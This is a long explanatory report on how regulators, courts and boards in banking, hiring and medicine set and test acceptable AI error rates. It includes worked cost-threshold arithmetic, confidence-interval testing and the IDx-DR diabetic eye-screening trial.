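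The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its supervisory framework (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). But OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations, according to Tolomia's *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (2026).

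The American approach works only if a bank has a good risk appetite statement that can cover AI. If the OCC narrows its 2014 standards as proposed, far fewer banks would have to maintain one.

### Australia and Singapore

APRA, like the OCC, expects firms to fit AI into their existing risk appetite. But its review of large firms suggests that they find this hard. Most recognised that existing standards applied to AI, yet few had turned them into working controls. AI risk spanned cyber security, privacy, conduct, purchasing and several other fields, each with its own checks, which were often not coordinated.

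APRA found that boards were keen on the productivity gains from AI, but many did not yet know enough about the technology to challenge managers. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or the effect on critical operations. For instance, a vendor might tell the lender's board that its model is 90% accurate, but if 90% of applicants repay their loans, approving everybody would be just as accurate. A director who knew this would ask for the model's sensitivity and specificity on the lender's own applicants.

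Firms were also weak at applying their risk appetite to staff who tried out AI tools. Many had written policies or checks that detected misuse afterwards, but APRA would have preferred technical controls that prevented it. Internal auditors and risk staff often lacked the skills to test AI systems, so they might have missed breaches they were meant to report to the board.

APRA asks boards to understand AI well enough to set its direction and challenge managers, and to receive reports that cover outside suppliers. Unlike the American regulators, it warns of stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to control AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. Its findings are the best available evidence that general standards can leave AI uncontrolled. But they are qualitative and come from a selected group of large firms, so they do not show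 how common each weakness is.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), is more explicit about risk appetite. It issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. Boards and senior managers should set a clear risk appetite as part of their oversight, Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. That includes generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, so the guidelines cover systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 about what further guidance on agents would be useful.

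Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to meet those on staff capability and on controls over a system from development to retirement. The order is sensible, since people who design a control need to know what limit it should enforce. But a board may have an approved risk appetite for a year before the firm can reliably measure whether it is staying within it. MAS guidelines are not law, and breaking them is not an offence, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk.

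The draft guidelines came close to the compromise between a separate AI risk appetite and a firm's existing one. According to the compliance consultancy Waystone (2026), they asked firms to add an AI risk appetite and thresholds to their existing governance and risk frameworks. An industry handbook published with MAS also includes AI risks in a firm's general risk appetite, according to the law firm Linklaters.

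ASIFMA (2026), a trade association with about 150 member firms in Asia's financial markets, agreed that boards should set risk appetite frameworks. But it called the board's other proposed duties too granular, and wanted committees and senior managers to handle day-to-day oversight. It also thought the proposed scope was too broad, because low-impact internal tools might need full AI governance, and said a complete inventory of AI uses would be an immense burden. Like the OCC, it wanted firms to judge a system's risk by how they use it, not by how complex it is.

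MAS had also proposed that a firm with material overall exposure to AI should set up a dedicated committee. ASIFMA objected that most firms already had risk and cyber security committees that could do the job. Deciding whether exposure is material is a harder problem, because a firm has to combine harms that have no common unit. MAS acknowledged this problem when it asked how firms should assess their overall exposure. Firms may have to use simple counts, such as how many consequential decisions a month depend on AI and how many of those decisions staff could take over.

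Singapore's approach and that of the United States are more alike than their wording suggests, because a bank could add AI thresholds to its existing framework, as MAS proposed, without treating AI as a separate category of risk. The main difference is that MAS expects a board to address AI specifically, whereas an American board need not. APRA's findings support Singapore's approach, because most of the firms it reviewed had not worked out for themselves what general standards required of AI.

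### The European Union and NIST

The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding and applies well beyond finance. Its strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, screen job applicants, or form part of a medical device that needs outside approval. The main duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider as well as a user.

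Under Article 9, a provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It must judge this for each hazard and for the system as a whole. It must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds that it chose beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. An employer that buys a hiring system can then compare the declared figures with its own limit and with the results from its own applicants.

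Neither article gives a number for acceptable risk or appropriate accuracy, or names the board as the decision-maker. Article 9 differs from risk appetite because it concerns danger to the people a system affects. The lender's board could not satisfy it by showing that the lender can afford its losses. It would need to explain why 1,800 wrongful refusals in 10,000 applications are acceptable, given what the lender could reasonably do to reduce them. Firms that must already manage risk under other EU laws may combine the two processes, but the Act still requires a separate judgement about AI. For a large company, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

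The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, applies these duties to credit and hiring systems from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A board should confirm which timetable applies to its system.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, publishes a voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). NIST deliberately does not prescribe a risk tolerance, meaning an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives, which banks would call appetite. It argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on context and use, and changes as laws and social norms change. Where no guidelines exist for a particular use, an organisation should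 define a reasonable tolerance itself and write it down.

NIST leans towards the OCC's view on whether to set a separate risk appetite for AI. It recommends that organisations manage AI risk together with other risks, such as cyber security and privacy, because the risks overlap. It sets one general limit, which is that an organisation should safely stop developing and using a system that is causing severe harm, or is about to cause significant harm, until the organisation can manage the risk. NIST also acknowledges that its framework may be hard to apply where nobody can yet say what level of risk is tolerable.

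### Hospital boards

American hospital boards have broad duties over patient safety but few specific to AI. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must track adverse events and focus its improvement work on high-risk and problem-prone areas. Its governing body shares responsibility with senior doctors and managers for setting clear expectations for safety. A board could reasonably include a limit on missed cases among those expectations, but the rules do not require one.

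The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to set up formal governance, test tools on their own patients, monitor them once they are in use, assess them for bias and tell the board about results and adverse events. The guidance is voluntary and lets each hospital decide what error rate is acceptable.

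The closest equivalent to risk appetite in medicine comes from product safety. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, a manufacturer's top management must set a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. In England, the National Health Service's standard DCB0160 similarly requires organisations that introduce health software to define criteria for acceptable clinical risk and have a clinician oversee the assessment. Both standards are about harm to patients, which a bank's appetite for losses does not measure.

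The usual tool is a grid that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and the rating depends on which patients the hospital counts. Suppose a model has 90% sensitivity for a cancer that 1% of patients have. Among 10,000 patients, it misses 10 of the 100 who have the cancer. That is one in 1,000 of all patients, which the grid may class as unlikely and therefore acceptable, but it is also one in ten of those who needed a diagnosis. A board that sees only the colour on the grid cannot tell which figure it has approved.

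### Can directors be liable for failing to monitor AI?

Directors may also have to answer to shareholders. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the courts have developed a duty of oversight named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments.

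The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the modern test for holding directors liable for failed oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must prove either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored it. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, so even serious carelessness is not enough.

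Most of these claims fail early. The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To sue without the board's consent, shareholders must set out specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially. They must do this before they can question witnesses or demand evidence from the other side.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that a claim can succeed. Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report on it. Blue Bell replied that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because food safety was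 "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had to make a good-faith effort to monitor it themselves.

A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not discuss it regularly, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The court let the main claims against the directors proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

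Delaware judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable for bad business decisions. In 2009 they dismissed the main claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored warnings about subprime mortgages, because judging the risk of a loss is a director's job. A board that sets its appetite for credit losses too high is therefore unlikely to be liable under *Caremark*. It is more likely to be liable if the company repeatedly breaks the law by using a model, for example one that discriminates in lending, and the board takes no interest.

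None of these decisions involved AI. The closest precedents probably concern cyber security, which is also technical and affects most companies. After hackers used SolarWinds' software to break into its customers' systems, shareholders sued, complaining that the full board had not discussed cyber security for about two years. A Delaware court dismissed the claim in 2022. SolarWinds had assigned the subject to board committees, whose oversight looked poor but did not amount to bad faith. The court also doubted that directors could be liable for failing to manage a business risk when the company had broken no law. An AI claim would face the same objections unless the company's use of the system had broken a law or endangered people.

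Suppose the lender were a Delaware company and a court later found that its model had discriminated unlawfully. If the directors had never asked for a report on the model, shareholders could cite *Marchand* and argue that lawful lending is as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice cream maker. If the directors had received a red trigger every quarter for a year and done nothing, shareholders could argue that they consciously ignored a warning. If the directors had ordered a repair that failed, they would probably not be liable, because they had tried to fix the problem.

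A written limit therefore helps directors show that they set up a system, but it also leaves a dated record of every breach they ignored. That record has become more important since Delaware amended its company law in 2025. Shareholders who investigate before they sue are now mostly restricted to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, which would include a risk appetite statement and its breach reports.

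Applicants and patients gain little directly from this duty because any damages go to the company. Boeing received the $237.5 million, and the families of the people who died had to bring their own claims.

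## How is an acceptable error rate worked out?

None of these regulators or courts sets a number for acceptable error, so each board has to work out its own. The arithmetic is fairly simple once the board has decided how much harm each kind of error does. That decision is harder because the errors harm different people.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can favour a lender that approves everybody, and it misleads even more when the outcome is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99% of patients but miss every case. Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when one outcome is rare, C4.5, a standard method for building models, often predicts the common outcome for everybody.

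Accuracy also gives both kinds of error the same weight, and software often does so by default. According to scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the popular free library uses a cut-off of 50% probability unless the user changes it, which is probably wrong for most tasks. A lender that kept the default would lend to someone with a 49% chance of not repaying.

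### The cut-off that costs least

Elkan's rule is to make whichever decision has the lower expected cost in each case. Suppose a default costs an American lender $6,000, and refusing a good customer costs it $600 in lost profit. If an applicant's chance of default is *p*, approving the loan has an expected cost of 6,000 × *p*, and refusing it has an expected cost of 600 × (1 − *p*), because the lender loses the profit only if the applicant would have repaid. The two are equal when *p* is 600/6,600, or about 9%. The lender should approve applicants below that figure and refuse those above it.

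In general, the cut-off is the cost of a wrongful refusal divided by the sum of the costs of a wrongful refusal and a bad loan. Only the ratio matters, so the board can set the cut-off without exact dollar amounts if it knows that one bad loan is as serious as ten wrongful refusals. A ratio of six would put the cut-off at 1/7, or 14%, and a ratio of twelve at 1/13, or 8%. The same method works for harms that aren't financial. If a hospital thinks a missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, it should flag any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 1/101, or about 1%.

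An analyst can easily count the same money twice by entering both a $600 gain for approving a good customer and a $600 loss for refusing one. This would raise the cut-off to 1,200/7,200, or 17%. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from one baseline, the lender's position before it decides. Refusing anyone then counts as zero, approving a good customer as plus $600 and approving a bad one as minus $6,000, which makes the cut-off 9% again.

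The rule also depends on the model's probabilities being right. Some models rank applicants well but give probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so the lender must use past results to find which score corresponds to a real 9% risk. Even good probabilities go out of date when the base rate changes. Suppose 10% of applicants defaulted when the lender built its model, and a recession raises this to 15%. If nothing else about good and bad payers has changed, Elkan's formula converts an old estimate of 8% into a new one of 12%, so the lender should now refuse an applicant it would have approved before the recession.

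### Whose losses count?

So far the calculation has included only the lender's money. Suppose a good applicant loses $900 when refused, perhaps by paying more interest elsewhere. If the board counts that loss too, a wrongful refusal costs $1,500 and the cut-off rises to 1,500/7,500, or 20%. The model and the applicants haven't changed, but the lender now approves people with twice the risk.

The table shows what this might mean for a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, of whom 90,000 would repay.

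| | Cut-off at 9% | Cut-off at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 15,900 | 7,200 |
| Bad loans | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Cost to the lender | $25.74m | $28.32m |
| Cost to good applicants it refuses | $14.31m | $6.48m |
| Total | $40.05m | $34.80m |

Moving from 9% to 20% saves applicants $7.83 million a year and costs the lender $2.58 million, or about $300 for each of the 8,700 extra good customers it approves. The board's real choice is whether to make that move.

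The $900 is also a rough estimate. If the true figure is $300, the cut-off should be 13%; if it is $2,000, the cut-off should be 30%. Applicants' interests also don't always favour more lending, because a default can ruin the borrower's credit record. If the board values that harm at $2,000, a bad loan costs $8,000 in all, and the cut-off falls from 20% back to 16%. A board that is unsure of these values should compare the results for several of them before picking a limit.

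It should also ask for the number of people affected, not only the rate. With the cut-off at 20%, the wrongful-refusal rate is 8%, which sounds low but means the lender wrongly refuses 7,200 people a year. The percentage depends on who is counted, as with the hospital's risk grid. The same 7,200 people are 7.2% of all applicants but 55% of the 13,200 people the lender refuses.

### Four ways to set the ceiling

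A board could set its limit at the error rate that minimises total cost, at the rate its staff achieve, or at the rate of the best alternative it could obtain. It could also put a fixed cap on the most severe errors. These standards can lead to different decisions about the same model.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year for a cancer that 100 of them have, and 20 of those cancers are fast-growing. The board considers one missed case as bad as 100 false alarms. The hospital can use one or two radiologists per scan, or a model with one of three cut-offs.

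| | Missed cases | Fast-growing cancers among them | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 15 | 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Two radiologists | 9 | 2 | 700 | 1,600 |
| Model, high cut-off | 12 | 4 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Model, middle cut-off | 8 | 3 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Model, low cut-off | 5 | 1 | 1,600 | 2,100 |

The middle cut-off has the lowest total cost of the three. The high and middle cut-offs both do better than one radiologist, but none of the three does as well as two radiologists. If the board caps missed fast-growing cancers at one a year, only the low cut-off is acceptable, and its total cost is higher than a single radiologist's.

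Minimising total cost requires the board to state its values openly, and it gives an answer for every case. But the answer depends on the prices assigned to harms, and some harms are very hard to price. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high. It can also justify a few terrible outcomes if there are enough small savings to outweigh them.

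Leaving costs out doesn't work well either. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase borrowed from the rules on medical devices. When the Commission insisted that this phrase ruled out economic considerations for medical devices, the bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew where to stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost analysis in a separate document (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*). Costs will probably influence a limit whether or not the board admits it, and others can challenge them only if they are written down. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators and the people affected to have a say in these judgements, which seems right when the board is putting a value on other people's losses.

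The second standard, "no worse than our staff", is easy to explain and protects people from a change that would harm them. But an organisation can apply it only if it has measured its staff's errors, which is harder than it looks. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis had an error rate of 13%. Earlier studies put human error at 3–6% for general X-rays but 10–14% for knee osteoarthritis. The model's error rate is above the first range but within the second, which is the relevant one.

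Research on courts shows that the human baseline can be better or worse than people assume. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of work on judges and algorithms, describes one comparison in which a bail risk score's recommendations were wrong more often than judges' decisions. Another study in the review found that a model improved on judges in cases where they made systematic mistakes. Test conditions also affect measured human accuracy. Some experiments told people after each prediction whether it was right, which seldom happens at work, and people were considerably less accurate in studies without that feedback.

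Comparing the model with staff also involves two kinds of error. At its middle cut-off, the model misses 8 cases while one radiologist misses 15, but it raises 900 false alarms while the radiologist raises 500. The board can call the model "no worse" only if it decides how serious a missed case is relative to a false alarm, a decision it may have hoped to avoid by comparing the model with staff.

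A board that compares its model only with its present staff may accept poor performance when a better option is available. The third standard corrects this. According to Ziosi and colleagues, European transport regulation has a similar principle, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. It can be hard to decide which options are available. Two radiologists per scan would be the best choice for the hospital in the table, but it may be unable to hire them. In a town with no radiologist, the alternative to the model may be a three-month wait, and a model worse than any specialist could still save lives. The standard also changes whenever a vendor releases a new product. Ziosi and colleagues warn that baselines can also become less strict. If each developer of advanced AI compares its model with its competitors' latest models, total risk can rise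 steadily without anyone exceeding a limit.

The fourth standard, a cap on severe errors, comes from industries where accidents can kill. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flying hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major industrial hazards in Britain, classes risks between unacceptable and broadly acceptable as tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. A cap prevents the worst errors from being hidden in an average. Its weaknesses are that someone has to define "severe", that a board can meet it by accepting many more minor errors, and that severe errors may be too rare to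 measure.

A sensible board would combine these standards, much as the British scheme does. It would cap the severe errors, choose the cut-off with the lowest weighted error score that meets the cap, and then compare the result with its staff and with other products. For the hospital, meeting the cap means 700 more false alarms a year than at the middle cut-off, but three fewer missed cases, two of them fast-growing. If the board decides that is too many false alarms, it can relax the cap, knowing how many more cases would be missed. The board may also need to re-examine the low cut-off's poor result against a single radiologist, because the table gives all missed cases the same weight. If a missed fast-growing cancer counts as 200 false alarms instead of 100, the low cut-off scores 2,200 and the radiologist 2,400.

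### Do people demand more of machines than of humans?

When asked directly, medical staff and patients often hold AI to a stricter standard than humans. The Copenhagen team polled 44 colleagues at a morning meeting after the knee model got its first patient wrong. On average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from humans but 6.8% from AI, which is about half the model's actual error rate. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much readier to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025) surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists for *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*. Of these, 52% wanted an AI that supports diagnosis to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, and 38% wanted the same of an AI for screening by non-specialists.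 People seem to feel similarly about self-driving cars. Claims Journal's *Survey* (2018) reported research suggesting that the cars would have to cut traffic deaths by at least 75% to win public acceptance.

The largest of these surveys found no consistent difference between the error rates people tolerate from algorithms and from human experts, although people were slightly stricter with algorithms in hiring. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, questioned a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about credit, hiring, reoffending and health. Except on credit, they asked half the sample about algorithms and the other half about human experts. People were strict with both, and accepted error rates of only 5–7% from algorithms while expecting 20–30%.

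Those answers also show how hard it is to think about rates. About 21 in 1,000 Germans default in a year. At the error rates respondents said they would accept, a credit score would catch 20 of those 21 but also flag 58 of the 979 who pay their debts. Roughly three-quarters of the people flagged would be good payers, which few respondents can have had in mind.

The double standard mostly fades when people compare options that differ in several ways at once. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, asked members and subscribers of a British eye charity to rank different ways of reading retinal scans. The 181 who finished cared most about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result, and least about whether the first reader was human. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient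 Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary visits about a rash. People were 32 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if its AI was better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner, and 18 points more likely if a clinician was present. Every visit involved AI, though, so the experiment can't show how many people would have preferred none. In research described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, people also favoured whichever option was cheaper, faster or more accurate, but they chose humans more often as the stakes rose.

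A board should be careful about turning the stricter attitude into a limit. If staff miss 15 cases in 100 and the board insists that a model miss no more than 7, it will reject a model that misses 10, and five more patients in every 100 with the disease will go undiagnosed than if it had accepted the model. Two of the Swedish women gave one good reason to be stricter with a machine, which is that its errors are systematic, so one fault can affect every patient. But a limit on how long a fault can go undetected deals with that danger more directly.

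### How much testing does a limit need?

The error rate measured on a sample may be higher or lower than the true rate by chance. Suppose the lender's limit for wrongful refusals is 8%. It runs the model on 500 past borrowers who repaid, and the model would have refused 35 of them, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 5% to 9%, so the test has not shown that the model is within the limit. With 5,000 borrowers and the same 7%, the interval would be 6.3% to 7.7%, and the test would have shown that the model is within the limit.

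The board therefore has to say whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the top of the interval. If it applies to the estimate, a model with a true rate of 9% will pass a test on 500 people about one time in four. If it applies to the top of the interval, bad models seldom pass, but passing a good one takes a large, expensive test. The second rule makes more sense where errors do permanent harm.

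When a test finds no errors, the rule of three approximates the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, as three divided by the number of cases, provided there are more than 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 cases in a row without an error would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, so a clean run of 300 shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% needs 3,000 clean cases. One error in the test raises the number needed for the 1% limit from 300 to about 475, and two raise it to about 630.

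Only cases in which the error could have happened count towards the total. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of cancers, a hospital needs 300 patients with cancer. If one in 100 people screened has cancer, it would have to screen 30,000 people. To show the same for fast-growing cancers, it would have to screen 150,000 people, which would take 15 years. No single hospital can verify such a cap from its own patients, so it has to pool results with others or test the model on a collection of old scans. The cases must also be independent, so 300 scans of 30 patients don't count as 300 cases.

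The rule of three is deliberately pessimistic, which suits setting a limit but not every calculation. Suppose a decision has two steps, and each has passed 300 tests without error. Adding the two upper limits gives 2%, but if each step really failed 1% of the time, the chance of both passing all their tests would be about one in 400, far lower than the one in 20 that the rule allows for a single step. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that pessimism compounds in this way, and adds that the rule can mislead people comparing treatments. A new tool with a short clean record can look worse than an old one with a long record and several known errors. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative" and using everything already known about the risk. A board can reasonably use the upper limit to decide whether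 a model is safe enough to start using, and the best estimate to work out costs.

A confidence interval does not correct for an unrepresentative sample. The 500 past borrowers had all passed an earlier credit check, so they were probably easier to recognise as good payers than the applicants the lender refused. The true wrongful-refusal rate could be well above 9%, and testing another 5,000 such borrowers would narrow the interval without removing the bias. Monthly testing creates a different problem. Each repeat is another chance of a fluke result, so the lender has to allow for that when it sets its triggers.

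### What a limit has to name

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and managers, gives an example of a tolerance statement for a travel company's chatbot. The error rate must stay "below 1% for trip bookings and inquiries". This limit is better than a promise of high quality, but a bad system could meet it in at least three ways.

The figure combines two kinds of conversation. If 95% of conversations are inquiries with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5% are bookings with an error rate of 10%, the overall rate is just under 1%. The statement also doesn't specify the period over which the rate is measured. If the company measures it over a year, a month in which 11% of conversations go wrong will pass as long as the other eleven months have no errors. The statement doesn't account for severity either, so a wrong answer about baggage counts the same as a ticket for the wrong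 day.

People care about what kind of error a system makes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated systems that look for people near the track. They gave perfect detection about 95 points, and missing even barely visible people cut the rating to around 70. They were more lenient when a system lost sight of someone very briefly.

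A usable limit for the American lender might be: "In any quarter, we will refuse no more than 8% of personal loan applicants who would have repaid, and no more than 2% without offering a review by a member of staff." The 2% limit covers the more severe error, a refusal that nobody will look at again. The lender still has to say how it will estimate who would have repaid, and how sure it must be that it is within each limit.

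## What error limits are used in lending, hiring and medicine?

Medicine has the most explicit limits of the three fields, because a manufacturer often has to agree on them with a regulator before it tests a product. Lenders measure their credit models closely but mostly choose their own thresholds. Many employers have only a rough idea of how accurate their hiring tools are.

### An eye test with a limit fixed in advance

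Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, and it can cause blindness without early treatment. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, which its maker now calls LumineticsCore according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, is software for detecting the disease in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software decides, without a doctor checking the images, whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist.

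Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. They set the criteria for success beforehand, with input from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can be sold in the United States. The goals were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The trial would succeed only if it showed with 97.5% confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity was above 77.5%. The team calculated that it needed about 149 people with the eye disease and 682 without it.

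IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial, so the team took precautions. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived and denied IDx access to it and to the results until the data were final. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded a separate, more detailed set of photographs without seeing the software's answers.

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and passed 556 of the 621 who did not, a specificity of 89.5%. The team had recruited extra high-risk patients to get enough cases, and after it adjusted for this the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%, both above the goals. But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial showed that true sensitivity was above 75%, but not that it was above 85%. A board that required the bottom of the interval to reach 85% would have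 rejected the software. Specificity met its goal even at the bottom of its interval, 88.3%.

Of the 892 people who completed the trial, 73 do not appear in those figures. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them. If the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still far enough above the floor to pass. The other 33 had images too poor for the software to judge, and ten of them had the disease. Under the FDA's conditions, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*, clinics should retest or refer such patients. If a clinic sends them home instead, those with the disease become missed cases that the sensitivity figures do not include.

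Most of the patients the software missed were less urgent cases. Specialists judged from the photographs that 38 people were in danger of losing their sight, and the software flagged 37 of them. When the specialists also used a more detailed scan of the retina, they identified 51 such people, of whom the software flagged 47.

Abràmoff and colleagues say only that the goals of 85% and 82.5% reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. They do not weigh a missed case against an unnecessary referral. They do cite earlier studies in which eye doctors who examined patients directly had an average sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same standard. The 75% floor is slightly above the highest of these, so in effect the software had to beat the doctors' average sensitivity in every study, though that may not be why the floor was chosen.

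Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists different goals, a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, for a rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022 for the same disease. The goals are therefore specific to each product and its trial. The FDA's rule for this type of device sets no minimum for either measure, but it requires manufacturers to report both with confidence intervals. Professional bodies can be more specific, as the British Diabetic Association was in 1997 when it proposed that screening for sight-threatening retinopathy should reach 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. IDx-DR's specificity in the trial would fall short of that, although the system was also designed to detect milder disease.

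An almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, ten points higher than in the clinics. In the clinics, staff with four hours of training took the photographs, and the software was compared with specialists who had better images to grade. A later Dutch study found a sensitivity of 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard. The same software could therefore pass or fail an 85% limit, so a board that sets one has to name the grading standard and the test conditions.

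### What do medical regulators accept now?

The FDA still leaves manufacturers to set the minimum accuracy for their AI-enabled devices. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), gives no minimum in its advice on study plans. Instead, the FDA asks manufacturers to state before a study what would count as success or failure and to justify this clinically, for example from earlier research. It also asks for results broken down by sex, age, race and other groups, and by clinic and make of equipment. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the draft was not yet final in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the next twelve months.

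The draft distinguishes devices that decide alone from those that advise a doctor. For an independent device such as IDx-DR, the software's own error rate matters most. For a tool that marks suspicious areas on a scan, the usual test is whether doctors do better with it than without it. Suppose a tool has 92% sensitivity on its own, but busy radiologists dismiss many of its warnings and their sensitivity rises only from 85% to 86%. A hospital that set its limit on the tool's sensitivity alone could accept it even though it helps radiologists find only one more of every hundred patients who have the disease.

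Error limits also have to hold when a model is updated. A manufacturer that retrains its model would normally need a new authorisation if the change could significantly affect safety, which discourages improvements. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can ask for approval of future changes at the outset. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. In a webinar on the previous version, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials explained that the manufacturer can release a change without another review if it is in the plan and meets the plan's performance criteria. If the change doesn't meet those criteria, the manufacturer has to check whether it needs a new authorisation, and in most cases it will.

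This process is the closest thing in medicine to a bank's limit, because both the number and the consequence are agreed beforehand. Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has already been through it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity criteria as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The manufacturer also had to show that the update was not materially worse for particular groups of patients. That condition matters because a new version could meet an 85% limit overall while getting worse for older patients and better for everyone else.

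The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless the provider described the change in the original one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that description must be, and that the EU's rules on medical devices have no exact equivalent of a "substantial modification". Like the FDA's guidance, the Act sets no general accuracy figure.

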